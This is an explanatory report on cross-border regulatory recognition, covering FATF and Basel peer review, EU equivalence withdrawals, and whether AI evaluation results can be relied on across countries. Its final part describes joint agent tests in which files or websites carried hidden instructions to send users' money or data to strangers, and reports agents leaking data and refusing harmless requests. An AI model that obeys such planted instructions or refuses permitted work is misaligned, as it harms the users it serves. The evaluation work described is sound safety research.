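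The IMF's financial sector assessments cover a country's whole financial system, including how well it would survive a crisis. IMF staff lead them, together with the World Bank in developing countries, so they aren't strictly peer assessments. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, does run peer reviews. These cover one topic across many countries or a few topics in one country. They often check what a country has done about the IMF's earlier advice, but they don't grade its compliance with international standards.

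The reviewers also rely on one another. The IMF can use the main findings of a recent FATF evaluation in its own assessment instead of investigating money laundering again. FATF expects the IMF or the World Bank to lead five or six of its members' evaluations in each round. The IMF or World Bank must follow similar procedures, and FATF's plenary must approve the assessment before it counts. This is mutual recognition on a small scale, and it seems to work because both sides use the same written standard and report format.

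### Do the reviewers go easy on one another?

Countries have reasons to grade one another leniently. FATF's members supply the assessors and are assessed in turn, so an official who grades another country harshly may face assessors from that country a few years later. Diplomats may also prefer not to embarrass an ally.

FATF has tried to make leniency harder. Outside reviewers look for inconsistent treatment, and changing a rating requires consensus, which makes it harder for a country to lobby against one it dislikes. A country on the grey list can take part in the regional groups that monitor listed countries only when they discuss its own case. But the consensus rule also helps countries in trouble. FATF needs consensus to issue a public warning, so in principle a few friendly countries could block one.

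The Basel Committee gave the EU a failing grade even though nine of the Committee's 27 members were EU countries, which is evidence against the most cynical view. The compliant grades that almost everyone else received are harder to interpret. They might reflect lenient grading, but the Committee says that many jurisdictions changed their rules because of its findings, and some may have deserved the grade.

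A proper test would resemble the American study of bank examiners, in which two supervisors took turns examining the same banks. FATF's evaluations allow a somewhat similar test, because the IMF leads a few of them and its staff don't represent governments that will soon be assessed. If IMF-led teams consistently gave lower ratings than FATF-led teams to the same countries, that would suggest the FATF-led teams were lenient. The comparison would be rough, since a country has to agree to an IMF-led evaluation and many years separate one evaluation from the next.

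### Laws written for the assessors

FATF counts only laws in force by the end of its inspection visit, so a government that has ignored a problem for years has a strong reason to rush a law through in the months before. Passing the law doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce it. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that grey-listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that have economic costs.

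Effectiveness ratings are the obvious remedy for this, and FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, relies on them more heavily. They are harder to game than a check of what the law says, though a government could still bring a burst of easy prosecutions before the assessors arrive. They also require more judgement. Two honest teams will usually agree on whether a law covers estate agents, but they might well disagree on whether a country's investigations are "moderately" or "substantially" effective.

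FATF has also changed what happens between visits. Evaluations used to be up to about 11 years apart, which left plenty of time for standards to slip. Under the six-year cycle described in FATF (2022), countries get three years to correct their deficiencies and automatically face further measures if they fail. FATF's president sends the responsible minister in each country a short list of priority actions. If a country weakens its system between evaluations, FATF can ask for a new report. FATF amended these procedures again in June 2026.

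### Whether powerful countries can ignore a bad grade

The EU's response to the Basel Committee suggests that countries can ignore a poor grade, at least when it has no consequences. Banks and investors already knew the EU's rules, and no other country shut out European banks because of them.

Grey-listing hurts more, but mostly countries with less power. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those more open to trade and foreign capital. Grey-listing may have the least effect on some of the financial centres where laundered money is most likely to go. Kida and Paetzold cite an earlier study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 that found little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking.

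FATF responded in October 2024 by changing which countries it prioritizes for listing. A country with bad enough ratings now gets priority if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector exceeds $10 billion. The least developed countries don't get priority unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they can have two years instead of one to improve. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round.

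Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British security think tank, thought this was only half of what FATF needed to do. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he called for higher standards for the international financial centres that still handle much of the world's dirty money. FATF does sometimes list rich places. Monaco had been on the grey list since June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and had substantially completed its action plan when FATF removed it 28 months later. But Monaco is tiny, so its case shows little about how FATF would treat a country the size of the United States.

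### What gives a grade its force

At a minimum, evaluations have to be public, because a government can bury a confidential report and its trading partners can't act on findings they haven't seen. FATF puts a country under review if it doesn't allow timely publication of its evaluation. The EU's case shows that even publishing an embarrassing grade may not be enough.

Market reaction adds a penalty that no government has to impose, but it is poorly targeted. Banks may drop customers across a whole country because of faults in one part of its system, and they have little reason to come back promptly when the country reforms.

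A link to market access is more precise, because the host decides in advance what a poor grade will mean. The link can be loose. Newsroom America reports that after FATF's October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their own policies. The EU is stricter. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes its mandate to identify non-EU countries whose regimes have strategic deficiencies. The Commission makes its own decisions but relies heavily on FATF's lists. ESMA must turn away clearing houses from the countries identified, so a poor grade for money-laundering controls can keep a clearing house out of the EU, however good its margin rules are.

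Assessors come under more pressure when more depends on their grades. A government that stands to lose access to a market will argue harder over every rating, and its allies will be more tempted to help. This is a reason to set the consequences before the assessment starts, as FATF does with its thresholds for referral, so that governments can't bargain over them once they know who has failed.

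## Three cases in which recognition was withdrawn

A host country can stop recognising a foreign regime it no longer wants to rely on. The EU has done this with five countries' rules for credit rating agencies, with the Swiss stock exchanges and with six Indian clearing houses.

### Credit rating agencies, 2019

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. EU banks and insurers use ratings for regulatory purposes, such as working out how much capital they need, but the law limits which ratings count. A&O Shearman's *EU Credit Rating Equivalence Decisions Repealed for Some; Reaffirmed for Others* (2019) lists three routes:

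- Registration. An agency that ESMA has registered in the EU issues the rating.
- Endorsement. An agency abroad issues the rating and a registered EU agency vouches for it.
- Certification. ESMA certifies a foreign agency from a country whose rules the European Commission has found equivalent.

The Commission found Canada's rules equivalent in October 2012, and it made similar decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Singapore and the United States. The EU tightened its own rules in 2013, and from 1 June 2018 foreign regimes had to match them.

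In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019), published in the EU's Official Journal, the European Commission accepted that Canadian law still met all the original conditions but found that it did not meet the new ones. For example, EU law now stopped an agency from rating a company if someone with more than 10% of the agency's shares also held more than 10% of the company's, while Canadian agencies had only a general duty to manage conflicts of interest. Canadian agencies also didn't have to base their fees on costs or consult the market before changing their methods.

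In July 2017, Canadian regulators proposed amendments to their rules and said openly that they needed them to keep EU recognition. That November, ESMA advised that the amended rules would be good enough if Canada adopted them by June 2018. But the regulators postponed the amendments in March 2018 and later put them on hold, with no new date. The Commission waited almost 14 months after the deadline, then repealed its decision to recognise Canada's rules on 29 July 2019.

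The Commission mostly pointed to rules that Canada didn't have, and nothing in the repeal suggests that Canadian ratings had become less reliable. This is closer to comparing rules line by line than to comparing outcomes, which the Commission says it prefers. It repealed equivalence for Argentina, Australia, Brazil and Singapore at the same time and on the same grounds, and renewed it for the other four.

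The repeals had little effect because ESMA had never certified an agency from any of the five countries. European firms could still use endorsed ratings, which don't require an equivalence decision. An EU agency can endorse the ratings of a foreign agency in the same corporate group if it shows ESMA that the foreign agency works to standards at least as strict as the EU's. The EU agency is then responsible for those ratings. An international agency could therefore adopt the stricter standards in its Canadian office even if Canadian law didn't require them.

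Agencies from Japan, Mexico and the United States had obtained certification, and all three kept their equivalence. Of the six jurisdictions without a certified agency, only Hong Kong kept it. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that governments would be slow to rewrite their rules to protect access that none of their firms used.

A&O Shearman believed these were the first equivalence decisions the Commission had repealed. Many observers took the repeals as a warning to Britain, which was about to leave the EU with matching rules and the freedom to change them.

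### Swiss stock exchanges, 2017–2025

From January 2018, EU investment firms had to trade any share that traded regularly in the EU on an EU venue or on a foreign exchange that the Commission had found equivalent. Without that finding, a German fund manager's broker could have bought Nestlé shares on a platform in London, which was then in the EU, but not on the main Swiss exchange.

The European Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017), two weeks before the rule took effect. It found that Switzerland met all four legal conditions: Swiss authorities supervised the exchanges effectively, the exchanges had clear rules for admitting securities, companies had to publish regular information, and the law prohibited insider dealing and market manipulation.

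But the decision expired after a year. In deciding whether to extend it, the Commission was to look "in particular" at progress towards a treaty on Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU. That treaty had almost nothing to do with the quality of Swiss stock exchanges. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019) explains that the treaty would have governed how the two sides interpreted and updated their roughly 120 bilateral agreements.

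Mondaq points out that the Commission's decisions for the United States, Hong Kong and Australia had no time limit. *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, an article from the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, reports that a draft of the Swiss decision, leaked in November 2017, had neither a time limit nor a link to political developments.

In December 2018 the European Commission extended recognition by six months. By then negotiators had agreed a draft treaty, and the Swiss government was consulting the public on it. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) repeats the earlier assessment of Swiss rules almost word for word and again gives the treaty as the reason for the short extension.

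In June 2019 the Swiss government asked for further assurances on state subsidies, wage protection and EU citizens' right to live in Switzerland. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, offered clarifications but refused to renegotiate. The Commission then let its recognition of the Swiss exchanges expire on 30 June, without having to repeal anything or find fault with them.

Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure, which the State Secretariat for International Finance describes in *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). As worded, the EU rule covered Swiss shares only because they also traded in the EU. From January 2019, foreign venues needed Swiss recognition to trade the shares of certain Swiss companies. On 1 July, Switzerland denied that recognition to EU venues, so they had to stop trading those shares. The EU rule then no longer applied to the shares,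 and EU firms could keep buying them in Switzerland.

Most of the trading that the EU venues lost went to SIX Swiss Exchange, the country's main exchange. McDowell (2020), in *The only game in town*, reports the exchange's figures for average daily turnover:

| Where Swiss shares traded | June 2019 | July 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIX Swiss Exchange | 37% | 50.9% | 52.7% |
| Firms dealing with clients from their own holdings | 22% | 25.6% | 23.9% |
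| Other trades off an exchange | 20.8% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Remainder, mainly rival platforms | about 20% | almost none | almost none |

The effect on investors is less clear. Virtu Financial, a trading firm, said small and medium-sized Swiss shares had become around 20% more expensive to trade. SIX reported that the gap between buying and selling prices for such shares had narrowed, from 0.204% in June to 0.189% in September. SIX gained from the change, so its figures should be read with some caution, but two fund managers also told McDowell they preferred having all trading in one place. Bruegel found little short-term effect on Swiss share prices or trading volumes. The law firm Loyens & Loeff mentions other drawbacks, such as sometimes higher trading fees and the loss of dual listings, in which a company lists its shares in both Switzerland and the EU.

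The expiry was supposed to put pressure on Switzerland, but it failed as leverage, and the main Swiss exchange ended up with more business. In February 2021 Britain, by then outside the EU, recognised the Swiss exchanges, which let trading in Swiss shares resume in London. The Swiss government abandoned the treaty talks in May 2021, and the countermeasure became part of ordinary Swiss law in January 2024.

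The dispute over share trading ended when the EU changed its own rule. Since 28 March 2024, the trading restriction has covered only shares with an international identification number from a country in the European Economic Area. Most Swiss shares have Swiss numbers, so EU firms can trade them in Switzerland without an equivalence decision. The Swiss government announced that it would end its countermeasure on 1 May 2025 (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list*, 2025).

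Switzerland's government is still seeking formal equivalence for its exchanges, though Loyens & Loeff considers practical access restored. A proposed Swiss law would put company disclosure rules under the financial regulator instead of the exchanges. Loyens & Loeff thinks this would strengthen the Swiss case but that the EU's decision would remain political.

### Indian clearing houses, 2022–2026

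The Commission found India's rules for clearing houses equivalent in December 2016, and ESMA signed cooperation agreements with Indian regulators in 2017. In 2019 the EU amended EMIR, its law on clearing houses, to require fuller cooperation from home supervisors, including agreement to ESMA inspections. ESMA had until 22 March 2022 to replace its old agreements.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) couldn't reach new cooperation arrangements with India. On 31 October 2022 it announced that it would withdraw recognition from six Indian clearing houses (ESMA, 2022). The best known was the Clearing Corporation of India (CCIL), which handles government bonds and interest-rate derivatives under the supervision of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervised three of the others, and the regulator of India's international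 financial centres supervised two.

ESMA's legal ground for withdrawing recognition was that it had no adequate cooperation arrangement with any of the three Indian regulators. It didn't say that the clearing houses were unsafe, and the Commission's equivalence decision remained in force. ESMA delayed the withdrawal until 30 April 2023 to give European firms time to adapt.

The dispute was largely about inspection. According to Rediff's *RBI-Esma MoU set to end CCIL impasse* (2026), ESMA wanted direct rights to audit and inspect CCIL for trades by European banks, and the RBI rejected this as "extra-jurisdictional". T. Rabi Sankar, an RBI deputy governor, wanted cooperation based on mutual trust and "deference to local regulations" (Ambey, *European banks get relief; can continue CCIL ops post Oct*, 2024).

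Both positions are understandable. ESMA was responsible for protecting European financial stability, and Icesave had shown the risk of a host country relying on a supervisor it can't check. The RBI would have had to let a foreign agency inspect the institution at the centre of India's government bond market, and it may also have worried that other countries would ask for the same right.

Some European banks complained to their own regulators, as Business Standard reported soon after the announcement. In February 2023, well before the withdrawal took effect, the French and German authorities said that they would not prioritise enforcement for the time being. ESMA noted this in its statement *Decision of AMF/ACPR and BaFin regarding actions relating to their domestic participants* (2023). The French authorities wanted their banks to leave the Indian clearing houses by 31 October 2024, according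 to ACPR's *Termination of membership towards Indian central counterparties* (2023), and Germany set a similar deadline.

That deadline slipped too. An Indian finance ministry official told Ambey that Crédit Agricole, Société Générale, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank could keep dealing with CCIL without penalty. Bhatia and Das (2024) reported the same from unnamed sources in *European banks to continue dealing with Indian clearing firms post October*. The banks' main alternative, going through Indian banks, would have cost more. Eighteen months after CCIL lost its EU recognition, some of its largest European users were still using it.

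Britain settled with India much sooner. In December 2023 the Bank of England signed an agreement to rely on the RBI's supervision, and it recognised CCIL the same month. BNN Bloomberg's *India, EU in Negotiations as October Deadline on Oversight Looms* (2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the agreement could be a model for the EU.

ESMA signed its own agreement with the RBI on 27 January 2026. Rediff describes the agreement as part of a broader free trade pact between India and the EU, so the trade talks may have helped. ESMA recognised CCIL in Tier 1, the lighter of its two categories, from 30 June 2026. On 4 September it signed a similar agreement with SEBI, which lets the three clearing houses SEBI regulates apply again. ESMA was then still negotiating with the regulator of the remaining two clearing houses.

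### What India agreed to

The September agreement, ESMA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), is not legally binding and gives ESMA no right to inspect an Indian clearing house. Under its terms, ESMA must send every request for information through SEBI. SEBI can refuse to cooperate if a request conflicts with Indian law or SEBI's own powers, or on grounds of "public and / or national interest".

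SEBI is supposed to tell ESMA as soon as practicable about any event that could seriously harm a clearing house, but it decides for itself which events are serious enough. In an emergency, it will try to provide all the relevant information ESMA asks for, as far as Indian law allows. ESMA can use confidential information only to check that the clearing house complies with the relevant laws, unless SEBI agrees to another use.

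Reserve Bank of India (2026) describes the January agreement as a framework for ESMA "to place reliance on" the RBI's supervision. India Shipping News' *RBI signs a MoU with ESMA aims to enable formal recognition* (2026) calls it a statement of intent to cooperate as far as each side's laws permit. Neither public description mentions a right of inspection.

India therefore seems to have won the argument over inspection, at least for now. The EU had made this easier by amending EMIR again in 2024, so that a home supervisor has to agree to ESMA's inspections only for clearing houses in Tier 2. ESMA's agreement with SEBI covers only Tier 1. If a clearing house supervised by SEBI became important enough for Tier 2, ESMA would need a new agreement and the dispute could return.

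ESMA did get a regular channel for information, which leaves it better off than it was after 2022. The agreement also sets a clear consequence if cooperation ends. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, and unless they replace the agreement within a reasonable time, ESMA will withdraw recognition after an adaptation period of up to two years. But France and Germany were reluctant to enforce the same sanction last time.

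### Why the EU ended recognition

The EU ended recognition in all three cases for reasons other than a fall in foreign standards, which seriously limits what the cases show about a race downward. They show that a host can withdraw recognition, but not that it would notice a foreign supervisor becoming more lenient, or act if it did notice.

The rating agency case comes closest to what a host would need to do to protect its standards. The EU raised its requirements, gave other countries several years to match them and then ended recognition for those that hadn't. If it had kept recognising those countries, their agencies could have served European firms under weaker rules than European agencies faced, and the European agencies would have had a good argument for relaxing the rules at home. The drawback is that a host can disqualify a good foreign regime just by adding requirements, whether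 or not they improve safety.

The Swiss case had no such benefit. Switzerland could not have kept recognition by improving its exchange rules, because the Commission had already found them good enough. Using recognition as leverage also makes it less informative, because an investor who learns that the EU doesn't recognise an exchange can't tell whether the exchange is badly supervised or its government is in an unrelated dispute with Brussels.

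The Indian withdrawal is harder to judge. ESMA had no evidence of a problem, but a host that can't get information might not see evidence until a clearing house is close to failure, so it is reasonable to end recognition before anything goes wrong. However, ESMA later agreed to a deal with no inspection right, which suggests that it had either asked for more than it needed or accepted less than it needed. The first seems more likely for small clearing houses, since ESMA already leaves nearly all the foreign clearing houses it recognises in Tier 1.

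### When a threat to withdraw is credible

Withdrawal usually hurts the host's own firms as well as foreign ones. Let L be the loss that the host expects to avoid by no longer relying on the foreign regime, and D the cost of the disruption to its own firms. Leaving politics aside, the host gains from withdrawing only if:

L > D

The home country has its own calculation. Let H be what it would lose if the host withdrew, C the cost of doing what the host wants, and p the probability that the host will actually withdraw. The home country gains from complying only if:

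p × H > C

If the home country would lose 10 from withdrawal and 2 from complying, it should comply when it thinks the chance of withdrawal, p, is above 20%. If D is much larger than L, the home country will expect the host to back down, so p will be close to zero.

For credit ratings, D was tiny because European firms weren't using the certification route for the five countries. The EU could therefore easily carry out its threat, but H was tiny as well, so Canada had little reason to comply. The threat against Switzerland was also credible, since the Commission did let recognition expire. H might have been large there if European investors had been forced off the Swiss exchanges, but the countermeasure made it small.

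British clearing houses are the opposite case. Losing EU clients would cost them a great deal, but cutting the clearing houses off could also seriously damage European banks, because so much euro clearing takes place in London. Moving the contracts would be slow and expensive, and a sudden break could leave banks unable to manage their risks.

The Commission has repeatedly extended the deadline for these clearing houses. In September 2020 it granted Britain equivalence for 18 months from January 2021, partly to give European firms time to reduce their reliance on London. In early 2022 it extended this to June 2025, and in January 2025 to June 2028. If the Commission doesn't extend it again, the arrangement will have lasted seven and a half years instead of the planned 18 months.

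ESMA considered ending recognition for the most important British services. In December 2021 it concluded that some of them posed substantial risks to EU financial stability, but that the costs of withdrawing recognition outweighed the benefits at that time. In the terms used above, L was large but D was larger. The text of the 2024 amendments to EMIR, published by the Council of the EU, mentions repeated concerns about too much clearing in some foreign clearing houses, as well as the danger of a "cliff edge" when Britain left.

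There is no sign that British standards have fallen, so the extensions don't show that the EU has tolerated poor supervision. The EU also has other protections, including ESMA's direct supervision of the two largest British clearing houses. But a bank that has seen the deadline extended twice has little reason to pay for an early move to a European clearing house. Each extension makes the next deadline less believable, which helps explain why the EU now requires some firms to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses. If those accounts work, they will reduce D and make a future withdrawal more credible.

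The Indian case also shows that a law making withdrawal automatic is not enough if the authorities responsible for enforcing it can choose not to. EMIR required ESMA to withdraw recognition when the new agreements were not reached, so India should have expected it to act. But national authorities had the job of making the banks leave, and they had to deal with the banks that would lose money.

Other hosts can also weaken a threat. When the Bank of England accepted the RBI's supervision in 2023, India no longer had to choose between accepting ESMA's terms and losing recognition everywhere in Europe. Outlook Business' *ESMA Takes Center Stage In Effort To Break Regulatory Deadlock* reported that the British decision had complicated ESMA's position. This looks a little like a race downward among hosts, with each under pressure to check less because another host already does. It may have been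 harmless because CCIL had few European users, but it would have been more worrying if European banks had depended on CCIL as heavily as they do on London's clearing houses.

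## Whether an AI evaluation result can be relied on elsewhere

ESMA and the Reserve Bank of India disagreed about who could inspect a clearing house, not about how to interpret its accounts. With AI evaluations, interpreting the result is often harder than settling who can inspect. A score describes how one model performed under one set of conditions, and a host country has to work out whether those conditions hold there too.

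### What has to stay the same

Suppose country A's AI institute finds that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and databases) leaks confidential data in 5% of test tasks. Country B wants to know whether its hospitals can safely use the agent.

The hospitals would have to get the same model A tested. The product name doesn't guarantee this, because developers update their models and the company that serves a model can change how well it works. For example, it might store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators record the provider as well as the model version.

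The safeguards would have to match too. If A tested the agent with a filter that blocks outgoing patient data and B's supplier leaves the filter out, the leak rate in B could be well above 5%.

A's testers must also have elicited the behaviour they wanted to measure. For capability tests, the Network's guide suggests using two to five tasks for experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they report, they can get a score that the model won't repeat on new tasks. They can also miss abilities the model has if they barely tune at all.

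People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so institutes often use a second AI model to score them, and a host that accepts the scores also accepts that model's mistakes.

Finally, the hospitals would have to use the agent roughly as A's testers did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) distinguishes a model from the system a company builds around it. A model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on that model might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund. The institute considers results for whole systems hard to compare across deployments.

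A result can still be useful despite a mismatch. If skilled testers switch off every safeguard and still can't get a model to do something dangerous, that is some reassurance for a host with different safeguards. A low leak rate in one company's office software is much weaker evidence about how the model would behave in a hospital.

### Why a bank's capital ratio is easier to compare

The 1988 Basel accord gave regulators an agreed formula for bank capital, so a foreign regulator with access to a bank's books could redo the calculation.

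A bank's capital ratio still depends on judgement. Somebody has to decide how much a doubtful loan is worth, and under later versions of the Basel accord many banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. An agreed formula makes two banks' figures comparable but doesn't ensure that either is accurate, as Landsbanki's healthy ratio before its failure suggests.

AI evaluators have the same problem with judgement, and they also lack an agreed formula, a common list of tasks and, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute notes, a universal pass mark for systems. Treating every model identically wouldn't fully solve this. The Network's guide recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but allows them to vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may produce poor results from another, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a bank's capital ratio.

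An evaluation also differs from a bank's capital ratio because it covers only a sample of the tasks that people might give a model, while the ratio covers all of the bank's assets. Chance therefore affects the evaluation score.

### The Network's joint tests

Members of the Network have tried testing models together three times. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early attempts. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. The American institute ran one set of questions in 14 languages and found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. In February 2025 a larger group tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones.

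*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which eight countries and the European Commission tested agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks each in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third group, a careless agent could cause harm, for instance by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

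| Share of tasks passed | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open) |
|---|---|---|
| Average across languages | about 46% | about 23% |
| Lowest to highest language | about 33% to 57% | about 14% to 35% |
| English | 57.1% | 24.4% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| French | 51% | 35% |

The English figures in the table come from the Canadian team's analysis. The French team's analysis, in the same report, puts Model A's English score at 60%, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

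An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or by failing to get its tools to work. Roughly 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended this way. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A host that saw only the pass rate couldn't know this.

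Another problem was that the two AI models used to judge the transcripts disagreed with human reviewers. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In one case an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

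Lenient judging can change a result considerably. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 20 of 100 tasks, passing 15 that people would fail and failing 5 that people would pass. The pass rate is then 10 percentage points too high. People are not a perfect standard either, since the reviewers disagreed about whether an agent could send somebody's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

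The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the cybersecurity part on two other models, E and F, using two collections of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 67% of attempts on Intercode and about 10% on Cybench. Both collections measure hacking ability, so a host's pass mark would not set a standard unless the host also named the test.

The test environment was also faulty. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle the agents needed to download a file that an ordinary browser could reach but the test machine couldn't, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten. A keyword search is crude, and a better agent might have found a way round these faults. Even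 so, the testers' setup caused some of the failures, and a host would have wrongly taken them as reassurance about the models.

These models are now old. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the exercise's first publication to July 2025, six months before the version by Seah and colleagues. The models' scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, and the exercise is more useful as a lesson in method. Its organisers said from the start that the scores weren't the main point.

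### The same scenarios in Singapore and Korea

A smaller study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether a result holds when a different laboratory runs the evaluation. The Singaporean and Korean institutes each wrote six office scenarios, and then both ran all twelve. In one scenario, an assistant had to send a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its own employer was thinking of suing that company.

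Both institutes tested the same three models with the same AI judge and scoring questions, and ran each scenario ten times per model. But they built their testing software separately. Singapore mostly used imitations of real tools, while Korea connected its agents to some live services. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing. The study uses its own labels for the models.

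| Scenarios | Model | Tested by Singapore | Tested by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five percentage points of each other, although Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results. In the sixth, Model B succeeded on Singapore's scenarios in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore but only 21 of 60 in Korea, a gap of 23 percentage points that chance would rarely produce.

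Even there, the two institutes got nearly the same result on safety. Model B leaked nothing in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's, though it got the task itself wrong more often in Korea. A host could have relied on either institute's result to judge the risk of leaks from this model, but the two results would have given it different answers about how useful the model was.

An agent can avoid leaking a secret by failing before it finds one. The institutes marked such cases "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, this happened with 2.1% of the safety questions in Singapore and 12.8% in Korea. The Korean safety score is therefore based on fewer real tests, and a host should ask how often the agent reached the risky step.

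The scoring went much better than in the joint exercise. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the scoring questions in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. These per-question figures slightly overstate the improvement, since agreement on whole runs in Singapore was 91.7%. Narrower questions probably explain much of the improvement. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email contained an API key (a password-like code), rather than whether the agent had behaved safely.

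### How much of a score is chance

If an institute replaced its tasks with equally suitable ones, the score would change a little. For a model that passes a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, as in one language of the joint exercise, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.078

The margin is about 8 percentage points either way, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 54%.

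The margin of error is larger when a host compares two tests, because chance affects both scores. If two institutes each draw their own 156 tasks, the margin for the difference is 7.8 × √2, or about 11 percentage points. The same model, behaving the same way, could therefore score 46% in a British test and 56% in a Japanese one.

Model A's gap of 9.7 points between English and Farsi is also smaller than 11, but the formula overstates the uncertainty in this comparison. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, so an analyst could compare the two versions of each task and leave out the chance variation from the choice of tasks. This requires the result for every task, so a host has good reason to ask for more than the average.

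Suppose a host sets a pass mark of 50%. A model whose true rate is 46% should fail, but on 156 tasks it has about an 18% chance of passing. If its developer can get three independent tests in three countries and show the host only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 44%. This can happen even if all three institutes test carefully. A model whose true rate is 54% should pass, but it would fail a single test about 14% of the time.

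The host could instead require the bottom of the margin to be above 50%, so a model would need to score about 58%. That would keep out most weak models but would also reject more good ones. Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of error, but halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and getting it down to 2 points would take about 2,400.

A perfect score on a small test does not rule out rare but serious failures. A model that fails none of 156 tasks could still have a true failure rate of almost 2%, which would mean thousands of failures per million requests.

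*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. The 95% range for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be any better.

These margins of error reflect only chance in which tasks were chosen. They don't include errors caused by lenient judges, broken test machines or tasks that don't resemble real work. A larger test with the same faults would narrow the margins without correcting those errors.

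### What the Network has agreed on

In February 2026 the Network published a list of principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty. The best-practice guide followed in July, at a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that one of its aims is to make evaluations easier to compare. The guide builds on an American draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment in January.

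The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers, mostly to measure capability. It explains how to choose a goal and an existing set of questions, elicit the model's capabilities, write the code, keep records and find mistakes. Much of the advice would have helped in the joint exercise. The guide recommends that evaluators start with small trial runs, compare the judge's scoring with human scoring, and read transcripts of failed attempts for signs that something other than the model went wrong.

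It leaves out much of what a host country would most want to know:

- tests of agents, although the guide considers much of its advice useful for them
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards
- propensity evaluations
- human uplift studies
- specialist assessments of whether a model can work at a professional level
- how to build a new evaluation
- how to interpret the results

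The guide doesn't cover tests of agents, such as the British test on Zero Energy. It also gives a host no guidance on what score is good enough. It was sensible to begin with the simplest kind of test, since the members could hardly agree on agents if they couldn't agree on multiple-choice questions. The Network is also supposed to give agents particular attention in its next round of work. For now, though, two institutes could follow the guide perfectly and still have no common method for the tests that matter most to a regulator.

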